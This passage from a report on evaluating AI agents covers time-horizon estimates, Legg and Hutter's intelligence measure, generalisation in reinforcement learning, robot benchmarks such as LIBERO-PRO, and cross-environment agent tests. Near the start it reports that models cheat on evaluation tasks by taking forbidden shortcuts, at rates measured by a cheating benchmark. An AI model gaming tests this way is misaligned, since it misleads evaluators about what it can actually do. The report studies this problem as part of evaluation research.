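| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Each way of handling cheating measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as intended, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take people 16 hours or more. Even if a model passed all five honestly, a failure rate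 of up to 45% on such tasks would remain plausible.

Cheating can also distort comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026) reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety built to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. The estimated rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. If two models have the same score on a test that does not detect cheating, the one that cheats more may be much less capable.

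Scoring errors sometimes count against the agent. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the scorer marked this as a failure. In another benchmark, some task instructions required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the scorer checked only one location. Anthropic advises developers to suspect that a task is faulty when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts. METR (2026) changed or removed tasks in its collection in January 2026, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to exploit.

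### What an average can hide

Evaluators rarely draw tasks at random from the work that users will give an agent. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, warns that researchers who choose the problems for testing their own method can bias the choice so much that they measure its best case. A program that generates new problems at random avoids this, because it defines both the family of problems and the distribution they are drawn from. That distribution may still differ from the distribution of users' own tasks.

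Tasks that a computer can score are easier to put in a benchmark, and developers can also use them for training. METR's update of November 2026 therefore included some tasks that need human judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their results on long coding tasks kept improving. Passing 299 random coding tasks would not have revealed either weakness.

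Even when the distribution is right, an agent can have a high average score and still fail every task in part of the family. The agent that cannot handle more than 100 blocks still scores 99% if puzzles that large make up 1% of the distribution, and a random test of 100 puzzles has a 37% chance of including none of them. Evaluators who care about large puzzles have to test them separately, and they need another 299 passes to show a failure rate below 1% on those puzzles.

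Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, published in 2007, is an average of this kind over an infinite family. For an agent π, it adds up performance over every environment μ that a computer can simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one whose shortest program is 40 bits long, about 1 in a trillion. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, following a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

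An agent that failed completely in 1,000 environments with 40-bit programs would lose less than a billionth of a point. However small a loss one is willing to ignore, an agent could fail in every environment outside some finite set and lose no more than that. Some weighting of this sort is unavoidable in an infinite family of environments. The measure still rewards breadth, because an agent must do well in many different simple environments to score near the maximum. But a high value of Υ supports a claim about a weighted average, and nobody can calculate that value exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

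Claim 4 concerns the worst case, which Hernández-Orallo defines as the lowest expected score on any single task. If the agent always fails one task, its worst-case score is zero, even if that task has almost no weight in the average.

### Does changing the distribution destroy every guarantee?

Angshul Majumdar uses this dependence on weights to argue that no agent is "generally intelligent" in an absolute sense. The proof uses one task that the agent solves and one that it fails. The agent looks perfect if all the probability is on the first task and useless if all of it is on the second.

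This is correct for any agent that fails on some task in the family. But Majumdar also proves that in a finite family, an agent's lowest average score across all task distributions equals its score on its worst task. An agent that solves every task therefore scores perfectly under every distribution. The Blocksworld rule does too, even though its task family is infinite.

Majumdar accepts that worst-case guarantees are well defined, but sets them aside because they are impossible or empty for very broad families of tasks. The argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo replies to such arguments that the theorems require conditions that are implausible in the real world, such as every problem being as likely as its opposite. For a narrow family such as Blocksworld, a worst-case guarantee is possible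 and useful.

Majumdar next asks how much the task distribution must change to push the agent's failure rate above the tolerated rate δ. A "cliff set" is a group of tasks that the agent fails and that a small change in the distribution can make more common. If a share η of the probability moves to a task the agent always fails, the agent's failure rate becomes at least η, so it misses its target once η exceeds δ.

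According to the preprint's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but the theorem only covers changes larger than δ. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1% and the agent's rate is 0.4%. Moving 0.5% of the probability can raise the rate to at most 0.9%, which still meets the target. An arbitrarily small change can break the target only if the agent is already at its limit. Even so, a change of just over 1% could break a 1% target, and evaluators might easily miss it.

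Another of Majumdar's theorems states that no finite set of test results can decide whether an agent meets its target under every possible distribution. This appears to conflict with the bound for a perfect record. The proof compares a distribution in which the agent never fails with one in which its failure rate exceeds the target. If the target is 1%, however, 299 random tasks would expose at least one failure under the second distribution 95% of the time. It is hard to distinguish rates very close to the limit, such as 0.999% and 1.001%, with a fixed number of tests. Evaluators can deal with this by leaving a margin and accepting that they will sometimes reject an agent that is good enough.

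### Could a program check every agent?

Majumdar's last main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is generally intelligent from its description. The result relies on Rice's theorem, an extension of the halting problem. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

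Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. Its undecidability result does not apply if the budget is fixed and both the family of tasks and the environment are finite. A checker can then run the agent on every task and stop it when the budget runs out. An agent that makes random choices can make only finitely many within its budget, so the checker can go through all the possible outcomes and add up the probabilities of the successful ones. This gives the agent's exact success rate on each task, and the checker can weight these rates by any distribution with known probabilities.

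Testing every Blocksworld puzzle becomes impractical as the number of blocks grows. A checker running a million tests per second would get through all 251,001 five-block puzzles in about a quarter of a second, but it would need about 110 years for all the ten-block puzzles. If each test used a language model and cost one cent, testing all the ten-block puzzles would cost about $35 trillion.

Whether an agent solves every task in an infinite family can still be undecidable even when the agent always stops. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that starts each n-block puzzle by running the program for n steps. If the program has not stopped by then, the agent solves the puzzle correctly, and otherwise it does nothing. Each run has a clear limit, and anyone can check the result on any single puzzle. But the agent solves the whole family only if the program never stops, so a checker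 that classified every such agent correctly would solve the halting problem.

A checker could still estimate this agent's average success rate. If it knew the probability of each puzzle size, it could test every puzzle of the sizes that make up 99.99% of the distribution, leaving an uncertainty of only 0.01 percentage points, though the number of puzzles might again make this impractical. The result also allows proofs about particular agents, since it rules out only a single procedure that works for all of them.

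## How are learned policies tested on new tasks of a familiar kind?

Many robots and game-playing agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. For years, researchers mostly tested a policy on the same game or simulated robot it had practised on. A high score showed that the policy worked there, but a memorised sequence of actions could sometimes score as high. To learn more, researchers can train a policy on some tasks in a family and test it on others without further training. They call success on the new tasks zero-shot generalisation. How much this success shows depends on how the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

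### Describing a family by its contexts

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes these tests using a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process represents one task. It consists of the environment's possible states, the agent's available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each step, and the probabilities of the starting states.

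The contextual version adds a set of contexts, C. A context c can change between attempts at a task but not during one. It might be the layout of a maze, the friction of a floor, a goal, or the seed (a starting number) from which a program generates a game level. The context can affect where the agent starts, what it observes, how the environment responds and what earns reward, but not which actions are in the action set. Each context therefore defines one task, C defines the task family, and the probabilities p(c) are the task distribution.

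A test needs one set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. If V(π, c) is the total reward that policy π earns on average in context c, the policy's score on a set of contexts is the average of V(π, c) over that set. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two scores:

gap(π) = score on C_train − score on C_test

A small gap between training and test scores can be misleading, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend comparing policies mainly by their test scores and using the gap as an extra measure. For example, a policy that solves 90% of its training tasks and 70% of new ones is better on new tasks than a policy that solves 60% and 58%. However, the first policy's training score is a poor guide to how it will do on new tasks.

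The agent may be unable to observe the context directly. A delivery robot is told which room to reach, but it may have to work out how slippery the floor is from how its wheels turn, and adapt as it goes. If nothing reveals the goal, no single policy can succeed reliably, as with the two mazes that look identical from the entrance.

### How many tasks the policy trains on

When a benchmark generates its tasks from seeds, researchers can control only how many seeds they use for training. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

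1. Train on one seed and test on the whole family.
2. Train on a small set of seeds and test on the whole family.
3. Train on the whole family except for a few held-out seeds, and test on those.

Passing the first protocol would be the most impressive, since a solution memorised for one maze is little use in the others. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that used it in their survey, probably because it is so hard. Under the second protocol, a policy can do very well on its training tasks and badly on the rest, so a good test score is evidence that the policy has learned a rule that carries over. Passing the third protocol shows little more than that the policy hasn't just memorised individual tasks, because training covers nearly everything that can happen in the test. Kirk and colleagues still think the third protocol should replace the older practice of testing on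 the training tasks.

A policy may need many training tasks to do well on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and has 1,000 time steps to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. Each seed produces one level. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

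*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended this approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Again, agents trained on a small set of levels did well on those levels and worse on new ones, and in some games the gap closed only after training on about 10,000 levels. Under the usual Procgen protocol, agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps and are tested on levels drawn from all possible ones.

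The test levels are a random sample, so the confidence bounds for passed tests apply to them, and a good enough result supports claim 3 (success on a random task with high probability). It is less clear what a closed gap shows about the policy. An agent trained on 10,000 levels may have learned a general rule for jumping over obstacles, or it may have seen something close to every obstacle a new level can contain.

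A family can also leave out the variation that would reveal what the agent has learned. The coin is always at the far right of a CoinRun level, so a policy that avoids obstacles and heads right will pass every level without looking for the coin. Testing on more seeds would not distinguish this policy from one that seeks the coin, but a single level with the coin in the middle could.

### Familiar values, new values and new combinations

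It is difficult to tell why a policy fails on a new seed, because the seed may change the layout, the colours and the number of enemies at once. In other benchmarks, researchers can set each factor separately and test values inside the training range (interpolation), values outside it (extrapolation), or new combinations of values seen in training.

Kirk and colleagues give an example with two factors, friction and gravity. During training, one factor varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1, so the two are never both below 1.

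| Friction in the test | Gravity in the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

Interpolation tests are usually the easiest to pass. A policy could succeed by storing responses for many friction values and using the one stored for the nearest value, so a good score is only weak evidence that it has learned how friction affects movement. Interpolation may still be all a user needs if friction never leaves the training range.

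A new combination of factors is a better test of whether the policy has learned the effect of each factor separately. If every training task has either low friction or low gravity, but not both, a policy could learn one response to each without learning to handle them together. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, although 50 single-factor examples would include every value.

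Extrapolation tests whether a policy still works beyond its training range, for example on more blocks than it trained on. Success is evidence that the policy doesn't just rely on stored solutions to similar tasks, but it covers only the sizes tested. Kirk and colleagues think standard reinforcement learning is unlikely to extrapolate, since nothing in the training determines how the policy should handle entirely new values. They expect success to require something extra, such as assumptions built into the network, experience from related environments, or adaptation during the test.

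Factors without a natural order, such as the type of an object, are harder still. There is no value between a cup and a hammer, so researchers can test only new combinations of familiar objects or entirely new objects. The survey ranks entirely new values of such a factor as the most difficult test.

The same test can be extrapolation for one policy and interpolation for another. Developers who use domain randomisation vary the training environment widely, hoping that the real environment will fall within the range. A test in dim light may fall within the training range of a robot trained under many kinds of lighting but outside that of a robot trained under only one. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the training tasks.

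### Robot tests that repeated the training tasks

LIBERO, a benchmark released in 2023, is an example of training and test tasks being too similar. A simulated robot arm has to carry out instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". There are 40 tasks in four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and in a standard test the policy attempts each task 50 times. Most policies researchers test on it are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for the arm. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations of the same 40 tasks.

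Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test uses the same instruction, objects, surroundings and rule for success as training. Only the starting positions of the objects change, by amounts too small to see. This is interpolation on one factor within a very narrow range.

They made a new benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, with five kinds of change:

- **Objects:** a different colour, texture or size.
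- **Positions:** the objects start in different places.
- **Instructions:** new wording for the same request.
- **Tasks:** a different target or action, using things familiar from training.
- **Surroundings:** a different background or lighting.

Three leading models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all scored above 90% on the original LIBERO tasks. On many of the tasks with new positions or new goals, their success rates fell to or near zero. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after an object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 stopped succeeding at about 0.4. The paper's abstract reports a collapse to 0.0%, but some success rates were higher. For example, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time with new positions in the Goal suite.

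Low scores alone do not show that a policy has memorised its training tasks, because a robot may understand a request and still miss the object. Zhou and colleagues therefore watched how the models behaved when the scene or the instruction no longer made sense:

- When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.
- When they removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood.
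- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot carried out nearly the same movements as before.
- A model that could put a bowl on the stove, and could also turn the stove on, failed when one instruction asked for both.

The first three cases have no correct movement, so they cannot measure the robot's success rate, but they suggest that the usual scene was enough to trigger a familiar motion. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% largely reflected memorisation of the training set-ups. Their evidence is strong for OpenVLA and π0 but weaker for π0.5, which sometimes found objects in new places. "Memorisation" applies only loosely, since even the weaker models could adjust to small shifts in position.

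### Which changes cause the failures?

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) examines in more detail changes that leave the goal the same. It varies seven factors in the original tasks, from the camera angle to the wording of the instruction, and reports average success rates of 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning.

Newer models' success rates fall less on new tasks. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, where it succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 attempts (96.75%). With no extra training and one attempt per task, it succeeded on 8,027 of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks (80.03%).

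| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Camera noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 79.1% |
| Camera angle | 0.8% | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Starting position of the robot | 3.5% | 31.9% | 60.8% |

All three models did worst when the camera or the robot started in a different place. On those two kinds of change, ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,992 of 3,149 attempts, or 63%. The overall score depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains, so the 63% is a better guide for a user whose camera and robot often move. A user whose equipment stays in place but whose lighting varies could expect a much higher rate.

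A learned policy can handle new starting positions well. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that scored 98.2% on the original tasks, 96.2% when starting positions changed, and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. The model still had trouble with changed camera angles and large rearrangements of the objects.

### Cosmetic changes and changes to the task

A new background or a reworded instruction is a cosmetic change, because a policy can still succeed by replaying old movements. When the cup is in a different place, or the instruction names the plate instead, the robot has to move differently, so replaying old movements will usually fail.

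In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) report results for the model VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-PRO's Object suite. The model succeeded on 89% of tasks with restyled objects and 99% with reworded instructions, but on none with objects in new positions and only 8% with new goals. Wu and colleagues warn that tests with only cosmetic changes can be too easy, since a policy may do well by largely ignoring what has changed.

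Some changes fall between the two kinds. Moving the camera changes every image but not the correct path of the arm. Moving the arm's starting position requires a new path at first, although the rest of the movement may be unchanged. Cosmetic tests are still useful, because a robot that fails when the lighting changes is not much help, but they cannot show whether the robot chose its movements to suit the instruction.

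*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that a different kind of model copes better with changes to the task. The team took Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and trained it on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and a reward only when it completed a task. At each step, the model receives camera images, reasons about what to do and gives the arm's next position. Training raised its success rate on the original tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%.

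Tang and colleagues compared it with π0.5, using other researchers' results for that model:

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four kinds of change | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |

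The success rates of π0.5 and the reasoning model fell by similar amounts on LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes are cosmetic. When the task itself changed, π0.5 lost nearly all of its success and the reasoning model lost 17 percentage points. According to Tang and colleagues, π0.5 tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene, regardless of the new instruction.

The size of this difference is uncertain. Wu and colleagues report higher success rates for π0.5, averaging 24.8% on new tasks and 26.8% on tasks with new positions across the four suites. Different versions of the model or the benchmark might explain the disagreement. Even with these figures, the reasoning model's success rate would be more than twice that of π0.5 on both kinds of change.

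It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating demonstrations may have made π0.5 less flexible, but the two models also differ in their original training and in how they control the arm. Reasoning does seem to contribute, because the reasoning model's success rate on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it was set to think for less than a third as long at each step. The longer setting took about four seconds per move even on very fast hardware, so its success depends on a generous limit on thinking time.

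The team also tested whether skills learned on some suites would carry over to another. After training on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, the model solved 39.0% of the Long suite, which it had not yet practised, compared with 0.4% before any robot training. Further training that included the Long suite raised this to 53.2%. Memorised movements could hardly explain the 39.0%, but the model still failed most of the new tasks, so it was far from having a general bounded method for them.

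### New combinations of familiar words

Language tasks test new combinations without interference from camera or gripper errors. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks gave no reason to expect it.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have answered this challenge with a network that learned small artificial languages. Some invented words stood for coloured discs, and others stood for rules such as "repeat the previous colour three times". The network had to infer what the words meant from a few examples and then translate a new phrase. Training on many such languages enabled it to learn another from the examples alone. To test for systematicity, Lake and Baroni showed one colour word only by itself in the examples, then combined it with the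 rules in the phrase to be translated.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They report failures at three levels.

The first level of testing uses a single set of rules. The test used Lake and Baroni's examples with 100 newly generated phrases to translate, and covered every assignment of words to colours. The network always succeeded on 51 of the phrases, sometimes succeeded on 24, and never succeeded on the other 25.

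One of the phrases the network often got wrong differed only slightly from one in the original test. The rule "x surround y" gives x, y, x, and "x after y" puts y before x. If blue is the colour that the examples show only by itself, "red surround blue after blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network got this phrase right for only 46% of the 4,320 assignments of words to colours. The original test used "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which means six blue discs. That phrase was a weaker test, because a network that put the two halves in the wrong order would still have got it right.

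At the second level, the network's accuracy depended on the choice of words and colours, which should make no difference. On the same phrase, the network was right 62% of the time when green was the colour that appeared only by itself and 16% of the time when yellow was.

The third level concerns the rules themselves. In training, rules had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour twice or eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to leave a single disc unchanged. It failed on rules outside the training range even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules either, which is a failure to interpolate rather than extrapolate.

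Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the examples, in case the network was reacting to one particular order. Shuffling raised the network's accuracy on the difficult phrase from 46% to 64%. The suggestion was reasonable, and the result shows that the original figure depended partly on the set-up. But Goodale and Mascarenhas see the improvement as a further sign that the network is fragile, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean.

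Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. Lake and Baroni had compared their network with human volunteers on only a handful of complex phrases, so people might make some of the same mistakes as the network. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly doubt that they would, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a colour three or five times but not four.

They also argue that correct behaviour would not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network could handle a language of four sentences by storing all four, but this would not explain why anyone who understands three of them also understands the fourth. The failures still count against Lake and Baroni's claim, since a network that mishandles so many phrases does not even behave systematically.

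### What a drop under variation refutes

A drop in success refutes the claim that an agent meets a given bound on every task in the varied family. One failure refutes a claim that the agent always succeeds, provided the task was solvable and the scoring was correct. If the claim allows some failures on each task, evaluators need repeated attempts. Suppose a developer says a robot succeeds at least 10% of the time on every LIBERO-PRO task. A robot with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts at a given task only about 0.5% of the time, so a score of zero would be strong evidence against the claim.

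Ma and colleagues tested ABot-M0 only once on each of the 10,030 variants, so their results cannot support this kind of conclusion about any one task. The results do show that ABot-M0 fails more often under some kinds of change than others.

An agent whose score drops may still have a general method that covers a narrower family of tasks. ABot-M0 passed all 500 attempts in LIBERO's original Object suite, which puts its failure rate below about 0.6% for those ten tasks with small shifts in the starting positions. Position varies continuously, so even this narrow family contains more tasks than anyone could store one by one. The model's 83.4% score on the LIBERO-Plus variants of the same suite does not contradict that result. In a factory with fixed cameras and constant lighting, the narrower guarantee might be all the owner needs.

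A narrower family is harder to find for Lake and Baroni's network. Restricting the rules to between two and eight discs would remove some of its failures, but many of the phrases it got wrong were within that limit. Its developers could keep excluding phrases until only the successful ones remained, but they could do the same for any agent. A claim about a narrower family needs a description that someone can apply to a new task before the agent attempts it, such as "objects within 0.2 units of their usual place". Evaluators can then test the claim on new tasks that fit the description.

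## Does the same agent succeed in kinds of environment it was not built for?

The tests in the previous section changed the tasks but kept the basic rules of the environment. CoinRun levels have different layouts, but the player always has the same moves, and a LIBERO agent always controls the same robot arm. A new environment can differ in what the agent observes, which actions it has and what those actions do. An agent that has practised finding products in an online shop might then have to push boxes around a grid.

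Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of test in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. An in-domain test uses new tasks from the training environments, like the tests on new CoinRun levels. A cross-domain test uses only environments that did not appear in training.

A language model can be tested across domains because people can describe almost any observation or action in text. The model reads which actions are available and writes its choice, so a single policy can operate in environments that have no actions in common. A network whose only outputs are the buttons of one game cannot be tested this way because it has no means of acting in other environments.

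### How new is a new environment?

Two environments can look different and still have nearly the same solution. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. To check that two games are different enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game has a 400-line solution, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too alike.

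This check makes it unlikely that an agent can pass the whole benchmark with one short trick. The agent needs either a large store of solutions or a procedure for working out each game as it plays. The check can still miss such a trick, because the designers may fail to find the shortest joint program.

A model may already be familiar with an environment that is new to its evaluators. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier benchmark in the series, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model still used the benchmark's own colours in its reasoning. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of material from the benchmark. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial model was trained in a similar environment.

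### Training in one environment and testing in the others

Researchers who train the agent themselves have more control. Liu and colleagues used four text-based environments:

- **ALFWorld:** household chores, such as slicing an apple.
- **WebShop:** finding a product that matches a customer's request.
- **Sokoban:** pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck.
- **SciWorld:** laboratory experiments with specialised tools and materials.

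They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. After 150 training steps, they tested it in the other three. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so they also trained a version to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own earlier attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives that version's success rates, averaged over the last four saved copies of the model and three repetitions of the experiment.

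| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them yet | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training raised the success rate in the practised environment by an average of 36 percentage points. In the other environments, the rate fell in all 12 cases, by an average of about 4 points. A version without the expert demonstrations did worse in four of six cases and slightly better in the other two.

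Some of these losses are forgetting rather than a failure to transfer. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had already learned something about three of the four environments, all but Sokoban, from demonstrations and earlier attempts. The version without demonstrations had practised briefly in WebShop, and its success rate there fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after it trained in ALFWorld.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and five environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but raised scores in the other environments by only about 3 points. The larger model improved in 15 of 20 combinations of training and test environments. Xi and colleagues started from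 models that had not practised in the test environments, so there was less to forget, which may explain part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results.

Some individual scores changed a lot, which the averages do not show. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Practice in BabyAI, a simple grid world, reduced the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the model had apparently learned to rely on that list.

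Transfer between easy and hard tasks in the same environment was far stronger. When the larger model practised only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The agent had mainly learned how to use WebShop, but an evaluator who saw only this result might conclude that it had learned a general way of solving problems.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments in turn. After training in WebShop and then in TextCraft, a crafting game, the larger model scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about as high as models trained in only one of them. One policy can therefore handle both environments, but its success in them is little evidence of how it would do in a third.

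The number of environments also limits the conclusions, however many tasks each one contains. By the earlier formula for a perfect record, an agent that succeeded in three randomly chosen environments could fail in up to 63% of the others, at 95% confidence. With five environments, the limit is 45%. Researchers also do not choose environments at random, because they need ones that already exist, run quickly and can score an agent automatically.

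### What predicted transfer

Liu and colleagues identified two features of the training environment that went with better results in other environments. The first was the amount of information the agent had to read at each step, which they measured in characters. The second was the difficulty of planning, which they estimated from the average number of steps per attempt, counting failed attempts as 50 steps.

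Training on Sokoban and SciWorld, which had the longest attempts, did the least damage to performance in other environments. Training on ALFWorld did the most damage, and its descriptions were the shortest, averaging 1,572 characters compared with 2,851 to 3,114 in the other three. Realism did not seem to matter, because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle while ALFWorld imitates a home. But four environments are too few to separate the effects of these features from those of the many other differences, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

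They tested the first feature by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. This raised success rates in 11 of 15 cross-domain cases, lowered them in three and left one unchanged. This is better evidence than the correlation because the tasks stayed the same. Still, the agent ended up better than before reinforcement learning in only one of the 15 cases, so the extra details mostly reduced the losses rather than producing a skill that carried over.

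Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect. Without the demonstrations, a model that wrote out its reasoning reached 73% in ALFWorld after training there, and one that gave its action directly reached 77%. In WebShop, where neither had trained, the reasoning model succeeded 15.2% of the time and the other 0.8%, so their ranking in ALFWorld did not predict their ranking in the new environment. However, models trained without reasoning sometimes did better at Sokoban.

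### Keeping the agent unchanged

A cross-environment test also has to control the harness. A developer who writes new prompts and tools for each benchmark gives the agent the same kind of help as the team that wrote a prompt for each size of block puzzle. A stricter test fixes the code, prompts and tools beforehand and lets only the environment's own description vary.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, as the closest precedent for this design. Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five language models on six benchmarks. They used wrappers to connect the agents to each benchmark but did not customise any agent for a particular benchmark's tasks. Among closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall scores than the choice of architecture did, though architecture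 still made a considerable difference for a given model. Agents repeatedly failed by stopping too early.

The way evaluators present a task may help even an unchanged agent. If the agent is given only shopping tools, the tools reveal that the task is about shopping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) removes this hint by putting the tools for every domain into one list, so the agent has to choose among them and do the work of the dispatcher described earlier.

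Rodionov ran one agent in three very different environments: 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 mazes from the AGI Maze benchmark, and the 89 practical command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could write programs and keep files as it worked. A small script started Codex, checked whether the task had ended and, if not, prompted it to continue. Neither the script nor the prompts contained anything specific to one environment.

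Rodionov compared two versions that differed in one instruction. Baseline told Codex to continue until it had completed the task. Stop-and-report told it to continue while it was confident, but to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. No person read the reports, and the script just restarted the same conversation, reminded Codex of the goal and suggested rereading the environment's description if necessary.

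This change raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points, depending on the model and its level of reasoning effort. The score is based on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed. In the table, "high", "xhigh" and "max" are increasing levels of effort.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted resets added | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
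| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

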